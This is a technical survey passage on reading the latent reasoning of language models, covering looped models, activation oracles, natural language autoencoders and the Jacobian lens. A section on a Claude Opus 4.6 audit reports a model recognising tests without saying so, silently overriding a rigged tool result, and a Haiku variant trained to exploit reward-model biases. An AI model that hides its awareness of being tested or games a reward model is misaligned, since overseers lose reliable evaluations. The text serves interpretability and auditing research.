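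Testing whether a latent state holds several candidates requires removing one of them. In the small graph above, deleting B from t₁ should stop the model from reaching D but not C, and deleting A should do the reverse. If the spread only reflects uncertainty about which word to write, neither deletion should have this specific effect. The inspector has to know each candidate's direction to delete it, and the model may still recover B from the question even after the deletion.

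| Explanation | When an edit changes the correct answer | When states change | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar code | The model follows the edit | Swaps between problems with the same intermediate value do no harm | Try probes of another form, or a transform suited to the task |
| Different steps | The model follows the edit | Swaps give the answer that another method predicts, or work at unexpected layers | Write down other valid methods and test each one |
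| Several candidates | The model follows the edit | Removing one candidate affects only the paths through it | Compare problems with more and fewer branches |
| Shortcut | The model often keeps its old answer | Swaps have little effect, or transfer only the cue behind the shortcut | Remove the suspected cue, or use facts never combined in training |

The inspector should run these tests separately on easy and hard problems, since averaging over all the trees in Brinkmann's experiment would have mixed cases where the model searched with cases where it guessed. If a model's answer changes to match the edits but no swap affects it, the model probably computes the steps elsewhere, such as at the question's token positions, and the inspector should repeat the swaps there.

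## Following the state of a looped model from pass to pass

Each pass of a looped model might carry out one reasoning step, or all the passes might repeat the same work and gradually refine the result. To tell which, an inspector has to follow the state from pass to pass and check whether it stops changing.

### How Huginn runs and what its loss scores

Much of the evidence comes from Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe how it computes each token:

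1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into a vector e at each position.
2. Each position gets a random starting state, s₀.
3. A block of four layers takes e and the current state and produces the next state, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁). The block receives e again at every pass.
4. After r passes, two closing layers and the output layer turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The model stores only eight layers, but with 32 passes the computation runs through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

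During Huginn's training, the number of passes varied at random. It averaged about 32 but was usually smaller and occasionally much larger. The loss measured how well the model predicted the next token after the last pass. The training text included a lot of mathematics, so some of those tokens were probably written-out solution steps, and the training was not strictly answer-only. But no term in the loss specified what a state should contain between passes.

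Suppose training draws 32 passes for one batch. The loss scores only the output after pass 32, not what the closing layers would have produced after earlier passes. To save memory, the gradient goes back through only the last eight passes, 25 to 32. Passes 1 to 24 affect the loss through the state they pass on, but the update to the block doesn't account for that effect. For another batch, training may draw five passes, and the loss then scores the output after pass 5. The block therefore has to produce a usable state after almost any number of passes, which favours states that stop changing once they are good enough.

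### When a repeated update settles

A state made of a single number is enough to show the main possibilities. Let each pass compute

$$x_{\text{next}} = ax + b$$

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a state that starts at 10 goes to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. The value 2 is a fixed point, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The state's distance from 2 halves at each pass, from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. With a = 1, the state goes 10, 11, 12 and never settles. With a = −1, it alternates between 10 and −9, which is a cycle.

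For a state of many numbers, a matrix A replaces a. If d₀ is the starting distance from the fixed point in each coordinate, the distance after t passes is

$$d_t = A^t d_0$$

This distance shrinks to zero from every starting state exactly when the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among A's eigenvalues, the factors by which A scales particular directions. If A multiplies one coordinate by 0.5 and another by 0.9, the radius is 0.9. After eight passes, 0.4% of the distance along the first coordinate remains and 43% along the second, so the direction that shrinks most slowly determines how long the state takes to settle.

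The example also shows why a looped model that settles needs the input at every pass. The final value of 2 depends on a and b but not on the starting value of 10. If the question entered only through the starting state, the final state of a model that settled in this way would not depend on the question.

### Which models settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 GSM8K problems. One of them, Retrofitted Llama, is an ordinary pretrained model that its developers later converted to a loop, and the other three had loops from the start.

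| Model | Input at every pass | Typical passes in training | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Yes | 32 | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | Yes | 32 | Settles quickly |
| Parcae | Yes | 8 | Settles quickly |
| Ouro | No | 4 | Keeps drifting |

One measure of settling is the distance from each state to the same layer's state at pass 128. This distance is zero at pass 128 for any model, even one with a = 1, where it falls by exactly 1 per pass until then. The curves for Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae suggest settling because they dropped early and stayed low. A small change between successive passes is weaker evidence, since Ouro showed it too. Changes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for example, shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

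Blayney and colleagues also tested 12-layer models with random weights to separate the effect of the design from that of training. No version settled unless it received the input at each pass. Most versions that received it did settle, but one that used Ouro's arrangement of normalisation did not. One unstable version looked settled when they compared only the directions of its states, because its state kept growing and each pass therefore changed the direction less.

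For the real models, they split the update into a linear part, with matrix A, and a nonlinear remainder. In a model that doesn't re-supply the input, the residual connection copies the old state unchanged, so A is the identity matrix and ρ(A) = 1. A model that re-supplies the input uses a learned matrix to mix the input with the old state. The measured spectral radii were 0.48 for Retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 for similar conversions of TinyLlama and OLMo-2, and 0.24 for Huginn. The Huginn figure means little because the model normalises its running vector in every layer, so the linear analysis doesn't hold for it. Even for the others, a radius below 1 doesn't guarantee that the state settles, since the nonlinear remainder also depends on the old state.

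Once the block's output has settled, the output of every layer inside it has settled too, but usually at a different value. Suppose the block has two layers, and the first adds 2 while the second halves the result, so that one pass computes 0.5x + 1. Starting from 10, the layers give 12 and 6, then 8 and 4, then 6 and 3, and they approach 4 and 2. An inspector who reads only the end of the block will see the values approach 2 but miss the first layer's values approaching 4. Similarly, if a looped model computes 12 × 34, the partial product 48 (12 × 4) could appear in a middle layer at every pass, even after the state has settled.

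Geiping and colleagues had also seen states that did not approach a single point. In Huginn, the state for the token "3" in one word problem orbited, and the state for "wrong" in another prompt moved steadily in one direction. They suggested the model could use this steady movement to count passes. These examples were hand-picked. Blayney and colleagues searched the whole GSM8K test set and classified only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens as not settled, or 0.14% with the long system prompt Geiping and colleagues had used. The exact rates depend on thresholds Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but such tokens were rare at every setting they tried.

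### What each pass repeats

Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens. The spread rose and fell from layer to layer within one pass, and the next pass repeated the pattern. In three of the models, one pass resembled a complete run through an ordinary transformer. The correlation with a comparable ordinary model was 0.89 for Retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. Retrofitted Llama's correlation is high partly because its layers came from the model it was compared with. Huginn showed no such resemblance, with a correlation of −0.24.

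This counts somewhat against the idea that pass 1 does the first reasoning step and pass 2 the second. But attention spread doesn't show what a layer computes. A program loop can produce a new intermediate value on every round even though it runs the same instructions.

Ouro has no closing layers, so its state at the end of each pass has to be in a form the output layer can use. On multiple-choice science questions, vocabulary projection gave the right answer more often at the end of a pass than in the early layers of the next one. Ouro apparently converts its state into output form and back again on each pass. Someone who inspected only the early layers would wrongly conclude that the answer had disappeared.

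### Running more passes than in training

Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro's attention profile changes substantially after the four passes it was trained with, while Retrofitted Llama's stays the same. They also cite published benchmark results in which extra passes worsened Ouro's performance but maintained or improved Huginn's.

Because those two models differ in many ways, Blayney and colleagues then trained small Parcae-style models that differed only in ρ, fixed at values from 0.25 to 1. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and prediction got worse beyond the trained range. With ρ = 0.25, prediction and attention stayed stable up to 128 passes. This is good evidence that an unstable update causes the failure, at least in small models of this design. They leave open whether settling helps or limits reasoning.

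Training, as well as design, can affect whether a looped model settles. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained looped models with exactly five passes and gave them the input at every pass. Running the models for 64 passes raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25% when the training gradient had gone back through all five passes, but by at most 2% when it had gone back through only the last two. One plausible reason is that a full gradient lets the model learn to do a different calculation in each pass. If so, models that settle may be less likely to work through a problem one pass at a time.

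### Looking for successive steps in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to write only the answer. It solved 19% of 2,000 problems with 16 passes. They read its states in two ways. One was vocabulary projection, and the other ran the state through the two closing layers before projecting it. These are some of the top words from one example:

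| State read | Vocabulary projection | Closing layers, then projection |
|---|---|---|
| After the block's first layer | 5, 3, 1 | answer, answers, clarification |
| After the block's fourth layer | unity, friendships, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same state can therefore decode to arithmetic with one method and nonsense with the other, and the better method changes within a single block. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to work for both the closing layers and the next pass. The closing layers are a natural choice for decoding that state because they were trained to do so. But they are two full transformer layers, so they may have computed some of the decoded numbers themselves.

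Lu and colleagues tested whether the model works through steps in order, using problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the 6 should become prominent before the 7. They kept 67 problems that the model had solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. At each pass they ranked both digits among all the words in the vocabulary. Both digits rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final answer generally ranked higher from the start. The order reversed briefly around the sixth pass, but Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

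This is evidence against one reasoning step per pass on these problems, but it doesn't rule out latent steps. Two operations this easy could fit inside one four-layer pass. The readings also come only from the last token's position, and the 6 might have formed at an earlier one. The comparison word, "the", is a weak control because any digit probably becomes more likely when the model is predicting a number. Tracking a digit unrelated to the problem would have shown whether the 6 rose because the model had calculated it.

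### Tokens that settle at different passes

An average over tokens can hide when each one settles. Huang and colleagues measured the relative change in each token's state:

$$\rho_{r,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{\,r} - h_t^{\,r-1} \rVert}{\lVert h_t^{\,r-1} \rVert}$$

Here h is the state of token t after pass r. (This ρ is unrelated to the spectral radius.) A token settles at the first pass from which the change stays below 2%. If the changes are 10%, 1.5%, 3%, 1% and 0.5%, and stay below 2% after that, the token settles at the fourth pass. The second pass doesn't count because the change rises back above 2% at the third.

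In Huginn, tokens settled at quite different passes, and a later token often settled before an earlier one. The correlation between a token's position and its settling pass was only 0.14. So an inspector can't rely on a single pass to read a whole sentence, or assume that the model finishes the start of a problem before the end. The threshold for counting a state as settled should also suit the model. With a = 1, a state above 50 changes by less than 2% per pass even though it never settles. This problem doesn't arise in Huginn because normalisation keeps its states from growing.

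The output can stop changing before the state does. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop as soon as another pass barely changed the next-token probabilities. It needed about 3.5 more passes on average for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. A person might expect mathematics to need more, so the number of passes is not a reliable measure of how much reasoning a question requires.

Huang and colleagues also cite a test that comes closer to showing whether the unsettled states matter. At each pass, a token normally attends to earlier tokens' states from that same pass. In the test, it attends only to their states from the final pass. This barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's collapsed. Later tokens in Huginn thus seem to depend on earlier tokens' final states and little on the intermediate ones.

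### Which passes the training data shaped

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, approach the passes from the training side. An existing method, TracIn, estimates how much a training example z helped with a test problem z′ by multiplying their loss gradients at several points in training. In a looped model, the gradient for the shared block is a sum with one term φ for each pass, so the influence splits into passes as well:

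$$I_t(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k \, g_k(z) \cdot \phi_{k,t}(z')$$

Here k runs over saved versions of the model, η is the learning rate and g is the gradient for the training example. For example, with one weight, one saved version, a learning rate of 1 and a training gradient of 2, test gradients of 3, −1 and −2 in three passes give influences of 6, −2 and −4. They add up to zero, so TracIn alone would miss all three.

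Kaissis and colleagues first applied this method to a small looped model that decides in n passes whether a string of n binary digits has an odd number of ones. On the string 0101…, the influence peaked every fourth pass. This led them to examine the latent state, which cycled through four clusters. They replaced the model's output layer with a table that maps each cluster to "odd" or "even". The table gave the right answer on every new alternating string and on about 93% of the 40-digit test strings.

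A running tally of ones would produce such a cycle. After each digit of 0101…, the number of ones so far is even, odd, odd, even, and then the pattern repeats. Kaissis and colleagues don't show that the four clusters store this tally, but the model clearly computes something useful without its state ever settling. It was trained on strings of 2 to 21 digits, and such mixed lengths make hidden steps easier to discover.

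On Sudoku, influence lasted into later passes for harder puzzles, which also gained the most from extra passes. In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, nearly all the influence on GSM8K fell in the last few passes, however many passes the model ran, and the final pass usually accounted for at least half. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its passes. A state that settles would produce the same pattern without a counter. With a = 0.5, a small change to b has its full effect on the result if made in the last pass, half if made one pass earlier, and a quarter if made two passes earlier. The last pass then accounts for just over half of the total.

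The method shows when training examples and a test problem have similar gradients with respect to the shared weights. It doesn't show what a state contains, or whether removing an example would change the answer. If training truncated backpropagation, as Huginn's did, the inspector also has to recompute the gradient through every pass, because the omitted passes would otherwise show zero influence.

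### Why a settled state can still be wrong or unreadable

At a fixed point, s = R(e, s), so another pass changes nothing, but the state can still be wrong. If the correct value is 2 but the model has learned b = 3 instead of b = 1, the state settles at 6 just as quickly. Lu and colleagues' results for Huginn show how large the gap between settling and being correct can be. Without written steps, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with four passes, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written steps and 64 passes, it solved 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking.

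Settling doesn't make a state readable either, since a model can settle into a state that uses an unfamiliar code. A settled state may also have lost the intermediate values that produced it. When Geiping and colleagues started Huginn from different random states, it followed similar paths and ended in similar states, so the final state depends mainly on the input. The model can reach that state without retaining the intermediate values 48 and 360.

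### A procedure for inspecting the passes

1. Find out how many passes training used, whether the number varied, how far back the gradient went and whether the block receives the input each time.
2. Run the model well beyond its trained range, for example for 128 passes. For each layer and token, plot the distance to the last state, the change since the previous pass and the size of the state. Then repeat with 256 passes. If the distance now reaches zero at 256 instead of levelling off early, the state is drifting.
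3. If the model starts from a random state, repeat the run from several starts. Different end points mean that one run isn't representative.
4. Read every layer of the block at every pass, both with vocabulary projection and through the closing layers if there are any. Track the expected intermediate value alongside an unrelated number of similar size.
5. Stop the model after 1, 2, 4, 8 and more passes, and record its answers to problems with different numbers of steps. If each extra step in the problem requires more passes, the passes are probably doing sequential work.
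6. Swap states between problems at one layer and pass, and check whether the answer changes as the swapped value predicts.

The last test can give a false negative in a model that settles. With a = 0.5, only 0.4% of a change to the state remains after eight more passes, because the model keeps recalculating from the original input. A swap at pass 3 of 32 could therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the state held the 48 and the next pass used it. The inspector should read the answer soon after the swap or repeat the swap at every later pass.

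This procedure suits models with many passes, but some newer designs have very few. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model that runs each layer twice before moving to the next, so it has no repeated block to follow. An inspector can still compare each layer's first and second outputs, but one change per layer is too little to show whether a state would settle.

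## Translating hidden states into sentences

Vocabulary projection can show a 48 in a latent state, but it can't show that the 48 came from 12 × 4 or that the model still has to add 360 to it. A probe can test for that relation only if the inspector thought of it in advance. Several newer methods use a language model to describe the state in sentences instead.

### Putting a state into another prompt

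*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) describes a method that can work without training. The inspector runs a model on one prompt, copies the hidden state at a chosen position and layer, and inserts it at a chosen position and layer while the model runs on a second prompt. For 12 × 34, the second prompt might be "The number X is the result of", which the model continues with the copied state in place of X. Vocabulary projection is a special case in which the state goes straight to the last layer.

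Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about inserted states. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues made them by fine-tuning copies of four models on about a million examples. Some examples came from conversations where the prompt reveals the right answer, such as a request for a paradox about quantum mechanics. Others, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), were classification tasks or required the oracle to predict the text before or after the states. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 GPU-hours. Karvonen and colleagues could then use the oracle on fine-tuned versions of the same model without retraining it.

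The wording of a question can influence the oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks the oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and presents the options in both orders because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

An oracle can also reconstruct the original text from the state and answer from that text, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a control that gives the describing model the original text and the question but no activations. The control worked just as well on some tasks, so success on those tasks doesn't show that a method extracts any information beyond the text.

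### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions with known answers. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and their method trains two modules together:

1. The target model reads some text. The researchers copy one latent state h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and scale it to length 1.
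2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a prompt that asks for a description, with the state in place of one token's vector. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, made from the lower layers of another copy, reads only z and outputs an estimate of the state, R(z).
4. Training adjusts both modules to reduce the average squared distance between h and R(z).

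The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because a gradient can't pass through the choice of words. Its reward is higher when the reconstructor gets closer to the original state. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

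Here h̄ is the average state. If the states' average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The Claude versions reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received a middle-layer state in place of a word. The researchers first fine-tuned both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to read a passage and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This first stage brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. The verbalizer therefore learned to write about a model's thoughts from another model's guesses rather than from known facts about the states.

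### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which estimates how internal features affect an output, supported this account.

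An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the auditors to suspect faulty training examples. They later found examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language, though the descriptions didn't prove that these examples caused the problem.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. They described 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response and counted the response if any description indicated a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives these rates:

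| Setting | Responses with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, the model never said it suspected a test. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion.

The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each description had a 0.35% chance of wrongly indicating a test, independently of the others, 16% of responses would count. The low rate in real conversations makes a constant error rate unlikely, but text that resembles a test might cause more errors. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

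Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed how test-like the situation was. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell in all of them, though several differences were within noise. When they shifted the model's states towards or away from a representation of being tested, the rate rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations they sampled. The second result is stronger evidence because the prompts did not change. These results support using the rate to compare conditions, but not to measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

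### Which representations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which parts of a state make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the state affects the last-layer state at the same position and later ones, and averaged the effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

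$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad t' \geq t$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by a Jacobian matrix averaged over many prompts, then applies the usual vocabulary projection. The averaging favours words the model could use in many contexts over words that matter in only one. The output is still a ranked list of single tokens, but it tends to remain readable in earlier layers, where ordinary projection fails.

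Each token has its own direction in the lens, and the J-space is the set of states that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's states, yet much of the multi-step reasoning tested depends on it. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents "spider" without writing it. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

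They also represented the hidden concepts without the lens, then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part gave the predicted answer on 61% of 90 questions, although that part held only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the outside part gave that answer on 28% of questions, and on 6% when they kept the concept's J-space content fixed.

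The method can also show the order of steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Opus 4.5, the top item on the list was first 21, then 42, then 49. Patching confirmed this order.

Some computations did not need the J-space. Claude could break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking the character count, even though no number appeared in the lens. Changing the J-space directions for the number didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked for the count, it did represent the number in the J-space, and the same change altered its answer. A model can therefore use information to guide its behaviour without holding it in a form it can readily report.

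Some of what lies outside the J-space may still be possible to put into words. The lens has no direction for a concept that needs several tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps worked poorly for small whole numbers. The model may calculate with those numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't match. Either way, failing to find 48 with this lens doesn't show that the model never calculated it.

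### When a fluent description is wrong

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the words in a description have their ordinary meaning. If the verbalizer swapped "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the error would stay the same, just as it did when networks A and B stored a sum in different codes.

Starting the verbalizer from ordinary summaries and penalizing it during training for moving too far from its starting behaviour both make such a code less likely. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. In the final versions, paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but all three changes can leave a false statement intact.

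False statements were common. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, a news report on the work, reports that descriptions were accurate about 64% of the time on general topics and 24% on specific quotes or numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that it rose as reconstruction improved in three open models. These rates cover only claims about the input text, which a reader can check. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about a model's reasoning.

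Small factual changes in a description hardly affect the reconstructed state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing one token turned the reconstructed state by 1.6 degrees, when it was already 22 degrees from the true one. The edit could at most narrow that gap to 20.4 degrees or widen it to 23.6. Training may therefore do little to teach the verbalizer to write a correct 48 instead of 84.

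The verbalizer can also do its own reasoning, as the strong nonlinear probe did on network C. If it can read 12 and 34 from the state, it can compute the partial product 48 and write that the state contains it, even if the target model never calculated it. The state might still be reconstructed just as well, because "12 × 34" already identifies it. Readers are also more likely to be persuaded by a plausible sentence than by a number.

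*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes whether a description is sufficient to rebuild a state from whether it correctly describes the state's role in producing the output. Reconstruction tests only sufficiency. It can also miss information that matters to the answer. A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the J-space accounts for at most 10%, so a description could in principle omit every intermediate value in the J-space and still score well.

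### Checking a description

The most direct check is to hide a known fact in a model and see whether the method finds it. Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit the supposed biases of a reward model, a system that scores responses during training. AI auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the training data found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without an autoencoder found it less than 3% of the time, even with other tools.

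This shows that the autoencoder helped, but the motive may not have come from the hidden states. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held information about the planted biases. However, text from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model, which counts against this explanation. If the verbalizer had relied only on its weights, the layer should have mattered less. Starting the verbalizer from an unaltered Haiku would be a cleaner test.

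Swapping activations can help show whether a decoder's description comes from the hidden state or the input text. The inspector can run the same text through a model with a planted fact and one without it, then give both states to the same decoder. Only the first description should mention the fact. For 12 × 34, the inspector could change only the part of the state that represents the partial product 12 × 4 from 48 to 60. If the description still mentions 48, the decoder probably recalculated it from the question.

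The reconstructor also offers a convenient way to change a state and test its effect on the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description so that it referred to a mouse, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference between the two, Δ, to the original state:

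$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and used "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the state with the reconstruction had no effect. The edit might have made "mouse" more likely even if the original state held no plan for "rabbit".

A second experiment avoids that problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The model gave odd answers more often when the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't supply the new answer, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't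 reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Continuous thoughts and looped models

There seem to be no published tests of natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or Patchscopes on continuous thoughts or looped models. The nearest work on continuous thoughts either projects them through the output layer or trains decoders to write the gold steps. For example, Chang and colleagues averaged small groups of thoughts before projecting them, while the Unified Latent Probe is a trained decoder. Such decoders learn which steps are likely, so their output can't show whether an unrestricted description would include the same steps.

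*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to the looped models Huginn and Ouro. When the researchers replaced a concept Huginn was about to output, the new concept appeared among its five most likely words in 124 of 126 trials. When they added concepts Huginn wasn't already processing, none of the 97 they tested reached the top 100. In Ouro, added concepts became the most likely word in 31% of cases.

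The paper links this difference to Ouro's training, which applies the output layer after every pass. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that Huginn's state settles quickly while Ouro's does not, so an added concept may fade before Huginn can report it. Training otherwise identical models with and without a loss at every pass would distinguish between the two explanations.

An autoencoder for continuous thoughts would need a different starting stage, because no text ends at a thought for another model to summarise. Summaries based on gold traces would reintroduce the expected steps. Compute would be a bigger problem for looped models. At 500 tokens per description, describing six continuous thoughts would take 3,000 tokens, but describing the state at every token of a 100-token problem after each of 32 passes would take 1.6 million.

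CODI would be a good place to start, because Cywinski and colleagues have already used swaps to locate its intermediate values. On their problems, a useful decoder should recover the first value from the third thought and the second value from the fifth, and its descriptions should change when those values change.

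## Training latent states to stay readable

The reading methods described so far have to work with whatever encoding the model learned in training. Developers can instead add a training loss that makes latent states easier to read. But such a loss can make a latent state encode an intermediate result, such as 48, without making the model use it to compute the final answer, 408.

### Losses that use a gold trace

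For the earlier example, (3 + 4) × 5, the gold trace is 3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35. Let s_t be step t of a trace with T steps, and let z_t be the latent state that replaces it. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using the trace in their GPT-2 experiments.

Staged step prediction follows Coconut's schedule. At stage k, latent states replace the first k steps, and the model has to write the rest:

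$$L_{\text{stage}}(k) = -\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} \log p(s_j \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_k, s_{k+1}, \ldots, s_{j-1})$$

The loss also covers the answer.

Embedding matching adds the squared distance ‖z_t − e_t‖², which pulls each state towards e_t, the average of the token vectors in its step. Text reconstruction adds −log D(s_t | z_t), where D is a decoder that has to write the step from the state. In these experiments D was another GPT-2, which plays no part in answering. Chen and colleagues added either matching or reconstruction to staged prediction, with equal weight, and recorded the best accuracy on GSM8k-Aug:

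| Training | Latent states per step | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Staged prediction, optimizer not reset | 1 | 24.7% |
| Staged prediction | 1 | 31.2% |
| Staged prediction and embedding matching | 1 | 23.2% |
| Staged prediction and text reconstruction | 1 | 34.9% |
| Staged prediction and text reconstruction | 2 | 39.1% |
| Written steps | none | 43.1% |

Even the weakest of these runs beat the answer-only models, which stayed below 19%. Reconstruction alone doesn't explain the 39.1% result, because that model also had twice as many latent states. With one state per step, reconstruction added 3.7 points, and adding a second state per step raised the result another 4.2. Chen and colleagues list no run with two states per step and no reconstruction, so it's unclear whether the extra states would have helped without it.

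Resetting the optimizer made a larger difference than reconstruction did with one state per step. The optimizer scales each update using running averages of recent gradients, and without a reset these still reflect the previous stage. Anyone comparing two supervision methods should therefore first check that both runs handled the optimizer the same way.

On the logic task ProntoQA, staged prediction scored 97.4%, compared with 80.8% for a model that wrote out its steps. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer both with and without thoughts, and these did almost equally well on ProntoQA either way, so the higher score doesn't show that the latent states did the reasoning.

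### Why matching loses information

Because the average ignores word order, even a state that matched its target perfectly would not show which number in a step was the result.

To find out how much this matters, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 the exact averages in place of latent states and trained it to answer from them. It reached 41.2%, compared with 43.1% for written steps, but this comparison favors the averages. A model that writes its steps has to work them out and can make mistakes, whereas this model received the correct steps, including the last one, which contains the answer. If it had received the same steps as text, it could have copied that answer.

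The lost order can't be the whole explanation, though, because 41.2% is well above the 23.2% that matching achieved in training. Chen and colleagues also blame the squared distance, which can be small even when a state points in the wrong direction. Suppose all 768 numbers in a target are 0.1 or −0.1. A state of all zeros carries no information about the step, yet its average squared error is only 0.01. Matching may also compete with staged prediction, because a state that moves closer to the average may become less useful for writing the next step. The runs used only one weight for the matching loss, and a smaller weight might do less harm.

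### Why reconstruction needed staged steps

The reconstruction loss did not help when the model had to produce all its latent states from the start of training and the only other loss was on the answer. The first latent state still received most of the gradient, as it had in the model trained only on the answer.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's signal being local. It rewards a state for containing "3 + 4 = 7", but doesn't reward the answer position for reading the 7. If so, the rest of the network would never use what the states contain. Staged prediction gives the 7 an immediate use, because the model needs it to write "7 × 5 = 35".

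The explanation is plausible, but their own probes suggest that the states were not very readable either. The table shows the loss of a small transformer decoder that they trained afterwards to recover the gold steps:

| Training | Decoder loss |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.824 |
| Answer and reconstruction | 0.775 |
| Staged prediction | 0.722 |
| Staged prediction and reconstruction | 0.375 |

Reconstruction cut the later decoder's loss by almost half when training used staged steps, but barely lowered it without them. The run without stages is therefore a poor example of a readable state that the model ignores, since the later decoder could recover little more from it than from an answer-only model. The original decoder and its model may have learned an encoding that the later decoder couldn't read. Measuring the original decoder's loss on new problems would help settle this.

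### Keeping answers responsive to edits

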